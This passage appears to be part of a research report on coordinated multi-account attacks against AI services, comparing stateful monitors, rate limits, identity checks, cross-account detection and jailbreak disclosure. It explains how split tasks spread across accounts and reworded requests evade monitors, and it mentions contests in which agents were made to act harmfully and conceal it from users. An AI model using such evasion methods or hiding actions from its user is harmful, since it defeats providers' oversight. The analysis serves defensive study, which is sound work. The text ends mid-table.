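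With 20 pieces there are 1,048,576 possible states, but the monitor needs little storage because it can record the current one with 20 yes-or-no entries, one per piece.

Identifying the dangerous combinations can be much harder. If the monitor has stored n items and can only test one combination at a time, with no pattern to guide it, it may have to test all 2^n subsets whenever a new request arrives. For 30 items, that is more than a billion tests. But harm usually does have a pattern. If adding information never makes a dangerous combination safe, the monitor only needs to run one test on all the stored items together.

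A monitor's small errors add up over a conversation. If a monitor misses a dangerous moment at most 1% of the time, the chance of at least one miss over 20 requests can be as high as 20%. La Malfa and colleagues also trained the models themselves to resist split tasks. One model's failure rate on a public test set fell from 22% to 7%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 7.6%.

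*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a system close to the record of yes-or-no entries. Experts list the components of each kind of attack in advance. After each session, a language model marks which components the user obtained, and the system adds them to that user's total. It flags the user once the total covers enough of any one list. Repeated or irrelevant sessions add nothing to the total and can't displace components already in it.

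In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third monitor that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from having any memory across sessions. Magnet's record helped most when the attacker repeated messages many times. On a separate sample, this repetition reduced the 20-message monitor's detection rate from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

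Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and the test covered just two kinds of harm. Isak and Dressman also assumed that the attacker uses a single user ID, and they left defending against multiple accounts to future work.

### When the pieces come from different accounts

The benchmark and the theorem make the same assumption. The monitor from Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues keeps a separate list for each user. La Malfa and colleagues allow for several coordinated attackers but treat them as one attacker whose requests all appear in a shared history. Neither result gives a provider a way to assemble that history from thousands of accounts.

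A group can remove most of the benefit of a monitor's memory by splitting a task across enough accounts. If one user sends all 12 pieces of a task, the monitor's list for that user can hold all of them. If 12 users send one piece each, every list holds only one piece, and the larger model's AUC should fall from 0.86 back toward 0.71, its score without a list. Longer lists wouldn't help, because the missing pieces are in other users' lists.

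The argument behind the theorem also applies here. If an account's history looks the same whether or not its owner's friends have obtained the other pieces of the task, a monitor that reads only that account has to treat both cases alike, even if it stores everything the account has ever sent.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues respond that setting up new accounts takes money and effort, especially if the provider checks identities, and that switching between accounts may look odd. Both points are fair for one attacker who has to create every account, but weaker for a crowd of real people who already have their own.

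### The first monitors with memory

The idea of judging requests together came from work on image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a picture of a dog for something else can make tiny changes to the picture, see how the classifier responds, and repeat thousands of times. The final picture may look ordinary, so in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tried to detect the series of queries used to make it.

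Chen and colleagues' system stored each user's pictures in a compressed form and measured how close each new picture was to its nearest neighbors among them. It raised an alarm if the distance fell below a threshold, which was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The provider would then cancel the account. Because the attacker could open another one, they judged the defense by how many accounts an attack would use up.

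A year later, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumed a more organized attacker who controls many accounts and passes partial results between them. The system compared each picture with all recent ones, regardless of sender. Attacks that needed thousands of queries typically triggered an alarm within the first six. No attack succeeded when the system rejected every query it detected, whereas persistent attackers beat the earlier defense 78% to 100% of the time.

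Pooling the accounts worked so well because the attackers couldn't avoid repeating themselves. The altered picture x_n has to stay close to the original x₀, which the researchers write as

‖x_n − x₀‖ < ε

for some small ε. An attacker searching within that distance has to send many nearly identical pictures, and ordinary users almost never do. Nothing similar constrains a split task. Maya's questions about Saturday, the cooler and the cousin's travel plans share no wording, and only someone who has thought of a party would put them together.

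### Monitors that look across accounts

The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 compares the meaning of conversations instead of their exact content, on the theory that the pieces of one attack usually reflect their common goal in some way. They tested it on simulated cyberattacks, each split across separate accounts and hidden among ordinary coding and web conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
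| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped, but the ordinary monitor did surprisingly well without access to the whole attack. This is partly because an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so a long attack gave the monitor many chances. With only a 5% chance of recognizing each request, it would still catch 75% of attacks with 27 requests (1 − 0.95^27).

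Refusing one piece doesn't necessarily stop a group, because another member can try that piece again. A useful second measure is the number of steps an attacker completes before the first refusal. At a more sensitive setting, looking across accounts reduced this number from about 37 to 25 among the attacks that took longest to catch. At that setting, 4.3% of harmless conversations were refused.

Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but the table doesn't clearly show this. The gap is about 11 points with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and between 6 and 12 points at 10 to 1, and the false positive rates differ. False alarms are a more obvious problem. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means 400 mistakes. Even if the monitor caught every harmful conversation, only about 40% of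 its refusals would be correct. That share would be lower on a real service, where harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than 1 in 100.

During the two months of testing, attackers could see how the monitor worked, and some found ways to make related requests look unrelated, so the monitor put them in different groups. The researchers responded by checking each request against several nearby groups. They say an attacker who works very hard to disguise their requests can still complete part of a task.

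*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well a provider can detect such campaigns using only the content of requests, with no payment or network data. The attackers were 50 accounts collecting answers to train another model, each about as active as a typical user. Monitors that checked accounts one by one caught almost none of these campaigns. Monitors that pooled the accounts caught campaigns with no ordinary requests mixed in during 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. When the accounts mixed in ordinary requests, only one of the three main pooled monitors still worked, catching 50% to 96%.

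These results are probably optimistic for split tasks. A distillation campaign repeats the same kind of request, whereas the pieces of a split task can all be different.

The 50 accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When the attackers' share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05% of the total.

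Ordinary users limit how often a monitor can catch a campaign, because they coordinate too, as when students all ask about the same homework. Suppose an innocent group whose requests look exactly like the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. A monitor that may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks can then catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. If α is 1% and π is 20%, that is 5%. La Malfa and colleagues' proof uses the same reasoning. In practice, one of Khilar's monitors raised alarms about as often for small groups of accounts that were only testing a model on a standard set of math problems as it did for real campaigns.

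The monitor performed much better when Khilar gave it 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a provider might identify from shared payment details. It then found nearly all the rest by comparing their requests. This test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

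## Rate limits, identity checks and cross-account detection compared

Monitors that read requests have trouble connecting the pieces of an attack when the pieces come from many accounts. A provider can also limit how much each account can do, check who opens it, or look for accounts that act as a group. These measures all make an attack harder, but they also burden people who have done nothing wrong.

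### What it costs to get around a rate limit

Suppose an attacker needs Q requests, an account can make L of them before a limit stops it, and each account costs c. The attacker then needs Q/L accounts and pays about

cost = c × Q / L

Part of c is the price of passing a phone check, in which the service texts a code to a new user's number. Businesses called SIM farms sell these verifications in bulk, and researchers have tracked their prices on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price in the year to July 2025 as $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

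The table shows what a million requests would cost. The $20 and $200 prices are illustrations.

| Cost per account | 1,000 requests per account | 100 requests per account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.26 | $260 | $2,600 |
| $20 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| $200 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

At 26 cents per account, a rate limit ten times stricter makes the attacker open 10,000 accounts instead of 1,000, which costs another $2,340. That is a negligible expense for a company training a model.

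A rate limit deters attackers only if the cost per request, c/L, is higher than the value of an answer to them. When an account costs 26 cents and allows 1,000 requests, each request costs 0.026 cents. A spammer who earns 0.01 cents per message would lose money, but an attacker who values each answer at one cent would carry on unless the provider cut the limit below 26 requests or raised the price of an account above $10. A limit that low would drive away ordinary customers, so raising the price is usually better, although it shuts out people who can't pay.

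The true value of c can be higher or lower than the price of a phone check. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At a 21% success rate, an attacker who paid 26 cents for every attempt would spend about $1.24 per verified account.

Free credit lowers c, sometimes below zero. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 sign-up credit. A 26-cent account with $5 of credit leaves its owner $4.74 ahead, so removing the credit would deter resellers, but a stricter limit would not. Okta, which sells identity software, found a reseller called Poison Claude with almost 900 users. It pooled accounts with $100 of free Amazon cloud credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price.

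Rate limits also do little against attacks that need few requests. Someone who split a harmful task into 12 pieces could verify 12 phone numbers for $3.12. Members of a jailbreak forum don't have to buy anything because they have their own accounts.

### Why someone has to vouch for identities

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a large network of strangers can't reliably distinguish many people from one person with many names unless a central authority vouches for their identities. The term "Sybil" for such fake identities comes from this paper.

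One alternative Douceur considered is to make each newcomer to a network solve a computing puzzle, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. An attacker with 1,000 times that computer's power can therefore pass as 1,000 people. Even that cap holds only if everyone solves a puzzle at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and collect identities without limit.

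Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If each newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who already has ten identities can admit as many more as they like.

A company that sells access to a model is already a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a solution. But a phone check has the same flaw as puzzles solved at different times. It only tests whether someone controls a number for a minute or so, and a SIM farm can then use the same equipment for another customer.

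An authority still needs a way to ensure that each person gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave none. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Identity checks and vetted access

Anthropic tightened its rules in September 2025 by barring companies that are more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. In April 2026 it began asking some Claude users for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says a user needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and stores the images.

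Only some users have to verify their identity, which limits both the inconvenience and the protection. If one new account in ten were asked at random, an attacker could abandon those accounts and pay about 11% more for each one that worked. Anthropic says some requests come from its routine integrity checks, so attackers' accounts are probably asked more often than others.

OpenAI uses identity to decide who gets help with sensitive cybersecurity work. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from an attacker, so a model that refuses both hinders defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

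The program is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. Daybreak's lower tier relaxes the safeguards on some models but not on the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released Astra, it gave a small group of testers, including the US government, full access to the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI didn't name the other organizations.

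Vetted access has an advantage over rate limits against a crowd of attackers. Ten thousand ordinary accounts can make ten thousand times as many requests as one, but none of them has the relaxed safeguards that approved accounts get. However, a single approved account could serve the whole crowd if its owner shares it or somebody steals it.

The security key makes theft harder, but perhaps not hard enough, because a key that protects only the sign-in wouldn't help a user whose computer is already infected. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who steal session tokens, the data that keeps a user signed in. Whoever copies a token can skip the password and any second check. One collection of stolen data, posted on Telegram in August 2026, came from 5,871 infected computers and held thousands of unexpired tokens for technology and AI companies.

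### The price of a verified account

There seems to be no reliable published price for an AI account that has passed an ID check. Qian reports that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to complete the checks, but the nearest price in the article is for iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin, taken from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold for under $30.

Two other prices are also poor guides to what a working AI account costs. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a site that sells trusted Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300. Okta found a vendor asking $40 for an account at an AI video company, but the offer was a scam.

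If each account cost about $30, a million requests at 1,000 per account would cost $30,000 instead of $260. That would put off most hobbyists but probably not a company that wanted to copy a leading model, and it would hardly matter to someone who needed only one dangerous answer.

Resellers in China offer Claude for 70% to 90% less than the official price. This discount is weak evidence that the checks have failed, because some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 such services in which "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Some resellers may also make money by selling their customers' conversations.

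Enforcement may raise prices. *The Game is Over* (www1.ru, May 2026) reported that Russian resellers were charging several times as much for ChatGPT subscriptions after OpenAI began detecting suspicious sessions, devices and locations more often. The report relies on a Telegram channel, so it needs better confirmation.

### Who gets shut out

Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or student cards, so some people with genuine identification will fail its check. Daybreak excludes anyone under 18 and isn't available in every region. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI removed some approved users because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission.

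Identity checks can also harm people who never use the service. Qian warns that when people are recruited to pass the checks, criminals could reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts, leaving the recruits with the legal trouble.

Okta, which sells the software it recommends, says AI companies should require passkeys (sign-in credentials stored on a device) when people open accounts. This would be less intrusive than asking for a passport. Okta says it hasn't yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but fraudsters have little reason to use them while most services don't require them.

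### How Facebook found accounts that moved together

Identity checks treat each account separately, while cross-account detection looks for groups of accounts. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system Facebook used to find accounts acting at around the same time.

SynchroTrap records which account acted, when, and on which object. The object could be a page the account liked or the network address it used. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time, such as an hour. The system calculates the Jaccard index for each pair of accounts over a period such as a week. If two accounts each upload ten photos from one address and eight of one account's uploads match eight of the other's, the index is 8/(10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. SynchroTrap treats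 clusters of similar accounts as possible campaigns.

Attackers could avoid matching by spreading their actions out over time, but that costs money because they often rent machines by the hour. Their customers also want a certain number of likes by a deadline.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed that over 99% of the accounts were malicious. Facebook's other defenses had missed 88% of the accounts, partly because two of the five features studied had lacked a dedicated defense.

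Facebook achieved this precision by discarding clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. A similar rule would miss the typical Twitch hate raid, which involves 32 accounts. The study also can't show how many large campaigns escaped detection.

Cao and colleagues argue that SynchroTrap limits even an attacker with unlimited accounts. Accounts that share a target need different schedules to avoid matching, and only so many schedules exist. If a week has w time windows, the number of accounts per target must be below

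C(w, w/2)

which is the number of ways to choose half the windows. With one-hour windows, w is 168 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far too many to constrain anyone. The true maximum may be much lower, but finding it is an open mathematical problem. The results at Facebook are much better evidence than the proof.

### Clio and other tools at AI companies

An AI service has no page likes or follows to compare across accounts, so a provider has to compare other things, such as the topics of users' requests. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A language model summarizes each conversation, and the system groups summaries with similar meanings. Another model then writes a title and description for each group so that staff can look for suspicious groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

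In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic's description of Clio as "privacy-preserving" applies mainly to its research on ordinary use. For that work, Clio discards groups with too few accounts and removes summaries that contain private information. Safety investigations skip both steps, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The research protections also have limits. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio.

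Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't find rare behavior, such as one extreme case of misuse, and that staff shouldn't treat the absence of a suspicious group as proof of no abuse. They give no figures for how many coordinated networks Clio catches or how often it wrongly flags one.

By February 2026, Anthropic had also built tools to detect coordinated accounts and to recognize distillation from behavior patterns. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which attackers used most to set up fraudulent accounts. Okta reports that Anthropic also had a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, which it planned to remove after developing other methods. A signal based on time zones inevitably covers many innocent people.

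### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 2,000 of them hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 1,900 hostile accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so its precision is

1,900 / (1,900 + 10,000) ≈ 16%

More than five out of six flags are wrong, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of innocent users. There are so many innocent users that wrongly flagging 0.1% of them produces more flags than all the attackers do.

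It can help a great deal if the provider acts only when the detector flags several accounts in the same group. Suppose the accounts fall into groups of five that share a payment card or some other trait, which makes 2 million groups, 400 of them entirely hostile and the rest entirely innocent.

| Rule | Hostile flags | Innocent flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any flagged account | 1,900 accounts | 10,000 accounts | 16% |
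| At least 2 of 5 in a group | 400 groups | 20 groups | 95% |
| At least 3 of 5 in a group | nearly 400 groups | 0.02 groups on average | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 5, but 0.1% of innocent groups act alike | nearly 400 groups | 2,000 groups | 17% |

The middle rows assume that the detector's mistakes are independent. An innocent account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag, so the chance that three particular innocent accounts are all flagged is one in a billion. The last row drops this assumption. If one innocent group in a thousand does something together that looks hostile, nearly all the improvement disappears.

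Innocent users' accounts often have features in common. Thousands of people may paste in the same prompt because a post about it went viral, or 30 students may ask about the same assignment from one school network. People in an office may share a network, a payment card and a standard prompt. Facebook found a few network addresses that each served more than 100,000 users a day.

Detectors' mistakes also tend to cluster by subject. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumé advice, security-related programming questions and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. A gaming club could therefore trigger several false flags at once.

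A provider can reduce false positives by flagging accounts only when they match in unrelated ways or over a long period. Students in a class share a network and an assignment but probably not a credit card, and the similarity ends when the assignment does. Sybil accounts may keep matching for weeks. But this rule can also miss forum members who share a jailbreak, because they pay separately and may each use it only once.

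The right response depends on precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers. If the provider banned all 11,900 flagged accounts, it would lock out about five innocent users for every attacker. If it instead required a ten-second puzzle for each account, the innocent users would lose 28 hours in total. If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each account, they would need nearly 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

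### Bans and replacement accounts

A ban reduces the number of requests an attacker gets from an account. If the daily limit is r and the provider bans the account after D days, L in the cost formula becomes r × D, and each request costs c/(rD). Rate limits reduce r, identity checks raise c, and faster detection reduces D, so their effects multiply.

Take a reseller that keeps 20,000 accounts running, about the size of the largest proxy network Anthropic described in February:

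| Cost per account | Banned after 10 days | Banned after 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.26 | $520 a day | $5,200 a day |
| $30 | $60,000 a day | $600,000 a day |

Even daily bans are a minor expense when accounts cost 26 cents, but they become a serious one at $30 per account. This assumes that replacements are always available. Qian found that separate businesses supply the accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, so banning one reseller's accounts leaves its suppliers free to equip another within hours.

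Between 5% and 15% of the Facebook accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught again, some after someone had passed the puzzle or phone check meant to stop them. The number of accounts it caught for fake likes and follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000 a week. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run short of accounts or were holding back to avoid detection.

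Many accounts labeled malicious belong to innocent people. Among the accounts that Facebook's staff reviewed for installing rogue apps, only 29% were fake. Attackers had taken over another 64% by using malware or tricking the owners. Facebook generally challenged the accounts SynchroTrap found and undid the suspicious actions, which was fairer to the owners than a ban.

### Sharing information between companies

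An attacker banned by one AI company can move to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. Useful indicators could include network addresses, payment details or the wording of a repeated prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also arranged an agreement to share information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the companies haven't published how much they use it.

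Sharing flags can also spread mistakes. If a company with 16% precision passed on every flag, about 10,000 innocent people could come under suspicion elsewhere. Companies should share only confirmed cases, or at least say how confident they are. Two companies that independently suspect the same account have a stronger case than either alone, unless both are reacting to the same busy network address.

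The company that receives a warning also has to act on it. Okta told Cloudflare, which helps websites handle traffic, about two addresses that Poison Claude used. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of one and had declined to act on the other as of July 16, 2026.

### Getting people to report jailbreaks

Many people who look for jailbreaks don't want to hurt anyone, so a developer can try to get them to report their discoveries privately instead of posting them on a forum. In the example with 5,000 attackers, the 50 dangerous ones had a 63% chance of getting a method if the hobbyists posted everything they found. If each successful hobbyist were equally likely to report the method privately or post it, that chance would fall to about 40%. The developer could also fix the weaknesses they reported.

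Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

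OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers who have been accepted into their programs and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The companies grade the findings by criteria that researchers can't see. The agreements may stop a researcher from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious flaw when crowds try the same prompt on every chatbot they can find.

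Anthropic runs a more open program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks against its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program doesn't pay, so it may appeal less to people who could sell what they find.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them consistently and alert every affected developer. Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has both experience and a professional interest in the subject. CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, is a good precedent for the proposal. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

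Some secrecy is still justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it would help the crowd. A time limit would give the developer a chance to fix the problem without letting it keep the report secret indefinitely.

### The defenses side by side

| Defense | Attack it stops | How it fails | Cost to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit | Scripts on one account, bulk requests of little value | Attackers buy accounts, and real crowds already have them | Heavy users run out of requests |
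| Phone check | Casual bulk sign-ups | SIM farms sell verifications for cents | People without a suitable number can't join |
| ID check | Large numbers of cheap Sybil accounts | Attackers recruit people to pass it or steal verified accounts | People without accepted documents can't join, and others lose anonymity |
| Vetted access | Unapproved users seeking the riskiest help | One approved account can serve a whole group | Minors and people in some regions can't apply |
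| Cross-account detection | Accounts with shared timing, content, payment or infrastructure | Small groups and people with separate accounts may not match | Classes, offices and viral fads cause false flags |
| Bans | Further use of known accounts | Attackers replace them | Wrongly flagged users and owners of hijacked accounts lose access |
| Sharing indicators | Attackers who move to another company | Attackers change cards and addresses, and some companies don't act | One company's mistake can follow a user elsewhere |
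| Jailbreak disclosure | Methods that well-meaning people find first | Some finders prefer to post or sell, and some developers ignore reports | Researchers may have to keep quiet indefinitely |

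## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a threat model should specify

An ID check makes it expensive for one company to run 20,000 accounts, but it barely slows down 20,000 forum members who each have their own account and passport. A provider therefore needs to know what kind of group it faces before choosing a defense.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who directs it | What members share | How they divide the work | How fast they adapt | Harm from one success or many |
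| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay | Nobody | The repeat command, screenshots | Hardly at all | Instructions posted in five minutes | Many |
| YouTube raids | Nobody, though someone posts the link | Targets, spare accounts | Hardly at all | Minutes to hours | Many |
| Jailbreak forums | Nobody | Prompts, votes, comments | A few refine prompts, most copy them | Unmeasured, but rewording is quick | Depends on the request |
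| Taylor Swift images | Nobody | Wording that beat the filters | Some search, others spread the images | Daily rounds | One viral image can be enough |
| Storm-2139 | Creators and providers | Software, stolen keys | Creators, providers, users | Unmeasured | Many |
| Distillation campaigns | AI companies | Accounts, extraction methods | Resellers get access, companies collect answers | Hours to a day | Many |
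| Influence operations | Managers | Personas, messages, targets | Writers, technicians, supervisors | Within about two weeks in one case | Usually many, but one planted story can spread |
| Split tasks | One attacker or a planner | The pieces and their answers | Each account asks for a piece | Unmeasured | One completed task |

The people who copied each other's Grok requests aren't in the table because most of them weren't organized.

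Having someone in charge doesn't reliably make a group faster. Tay's users were passing on instructions within five minutes, while MiniMax, which could redirect its accounts centrally, took up to a day to move half its traffic to a new model. Copying three words is much easier than rerouting thousands of accounts, so speed probably depends more on how easy the discovery is to act on than on whether anyone is in charge.

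Groups divide labor more when access is difficult. Anyone with a Twitter account could abuse Tay, so attackers had no need to delegate. Storm-2139's buyers needed stolen keys and special software, and most of them couldn't have obtained either without help.

### Loose crowds, markets and directed organizations

The table contains three kinds of group, and they have different weak points.

In a loose crowd, nobody can give orders. People join for fun, status or a shared grievance, and they leave when they get bored. Bans work poorly because no member is essential. The crowd depends on the weaknesses its members discover, so the best defense is to fix each one quickly, along with its obvious variants. It also helps to make successful attacks harder to see and copy, and to give hobbyists a reason to report what they find.

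In a market, sellers supply buyers who may never meet each other. Storm-2139 worked this way, and so do the resellers of cheap Claude access. Buyers don't need skill or loyalty, but they all depend on the seller. A provider can replace stolen keys, end the free credit that resellers collect, or raise the price of accounts until reselling loses money. Suing individual buyers is slow and leaves the supply in place.

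A directed organization has managers who assign work and pay for it. Its staff keep going after a failure, and its budget can absorb higher prices. The Internet Research Agency's wider program had more than $1.25 million a month, enough to buy over 41,000 verified accounts at $30 each. But one plan carried out through many accounts tends to leave a common pattern, so cross-account detection works best against this kind of group. Attribution is also more useful here than against a loose crowd, because it can identify an organization to sue, sanction or expose.

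Real attacks can combine these types. The companies that ran the distillation campaigns bought access in a market, so a provider could weaken the campaigns by acting against the resellers, even without knowing which company was the customer. A threat model should describe each part of such a chain separately.

### Is a crowd just one attacker with a larger budget?

Security engineers already plan for attackers who control many machines and accounts. A skeptic could say that 5,000 cooperating people are equivalent to one person with 5,000 accounts, so the only change threat models need is a larger number of accounts.

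La Malfa and colleagues proved a version of this claim. Suppose m attackers act in each round, and attacker j sends the prompt x_j. Together they send a joint prompt, x = (x_1, …, x_m). They all know the group's aim, ω, and everything that has happened so far, h. They also see the same random signal, ξ, such as the result of a shared coin toss. If attacker j's rule is to send x_j with probability g_j, the group sends x with probability

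σ(x | ω, h) = Σ_ξ λ(ξ) × g_1(x_1 | ξ, ω, h) × … × g_m(x_m | ξ, ω, h)

where λ(ξ) is the probability of each signal. One attacker who writes all m prompts could simply choose x with probability σ, so a single attacker can do anything the group can.

The group can also imitate a single attacker by using the whole joint prompt as the signal and having each member send their own part. Against any given defender, the group and the single attacker can therefore produce the same conversations with the same probabilities, so their best chance of success is the same.

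Two members need to send pieces A and B, one each, and want to vary who sends which. If each tosses their own coin, they send the same piece half the time. With a shared signal, such as one coin they both watch, they can vary who sends which without ever sending the same piece.

The two members could also do without the signal by agreeing beforehand that the first always sends A and the second always sends B. Against a defense with fixed rules, at least one of the best plans involves no randomness, so a group that agrees on such a plan loses nothing by not having a signal. The signal helps only when a defender could take advantage of predictable behavior.

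La Malfa and colleagues use the result to justify studying one attacker. They point out that a defense that is safe against a fully coordinated group is also safe against a less coordinated one. This is a good reason to plan for full coordination when a single failure would be catastrophic. But most providers can't afford a defense that never fails, so they also need to know how real groups fall short of full coordination.

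### Where the equivalence breaks down

The biggest problem is that the defender in the proof has nearly the opposite information from a real provider. The defender's observations come from one joint record of the group's prompts, and the defender doesn't know which member sent which part. A real provider knows which account sent each request but not which accounts belong to the group, so it can't assemble the joint record.

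The other conditions tend to fail in ways that hurt the attackers. Members rarely know everything the others have tried. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible ways to attack a model and exactly one works. A single attacker who tries 500 different ones has a 50% chance of finding it. If 50 people each try ten at random without comparing notes, they also make 500 attempts, but many are duplicates. Their chance is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, and they would need 69 people to reach 50%.

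Many members also contribute little or nothing. Most of the accounts that shared jailbreaks in 2023 did so only once, and that count excludes people who only copied them. A forum's membership is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people could use a method, but a poor one of how many are trying to find new methods.

Members can also want different things. A hobbyist who enjoys beating a filter may be horrified by someone who wants to build a weapon. Some 4chan users refused to join attacks on online meetings, and suspected members of Storm-2139 turned on each other after Microsoft sued.

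Each extra member is another person who might leak. If every member independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing the group in a given month, a group of 50 has a 22% chance of exposure that month and a group of 500 has a 92% chance. The 0.5% is invented, and real leaks probably aren't independent. One person with 500 accounts has no other members who could leak. But that person's arrest would end the attack, while the arrest of one member would barely affect an attack by a crowd of 500.

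The skeptic's description, "one attacker with a larger budget", is therefore roughly right for a company that runs thousands of accounts from one office, at least as far as the attacker's abilities go. A loose crowd searches less efficiently than this description implies, and is harder to stop completely. In both cases, the description leaves out what the provider can see.

### Contests as measured crowds

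Forum members don't publish how many attempts they make. In public red-teaming contests, where people try to break an AI system's safeguards with the developer's permission, organizers can count the attempts.

Anthropic held a jailbreaking contest in February 2025 to test a set of classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of the four, a team of two people, used a universal jailbreak, and another entrant's method was borderline universal.

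The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, an average of about 11 hours each. All 339 passed the first question, which suggests Anthropic didn't count people who failed it. In an earlier test of a stricter prototype, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger, month-long contest held that spring. Participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which participants hid instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To win, they usually had to make the agent do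 something harmful and not tell its user.

| Contest | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Prizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
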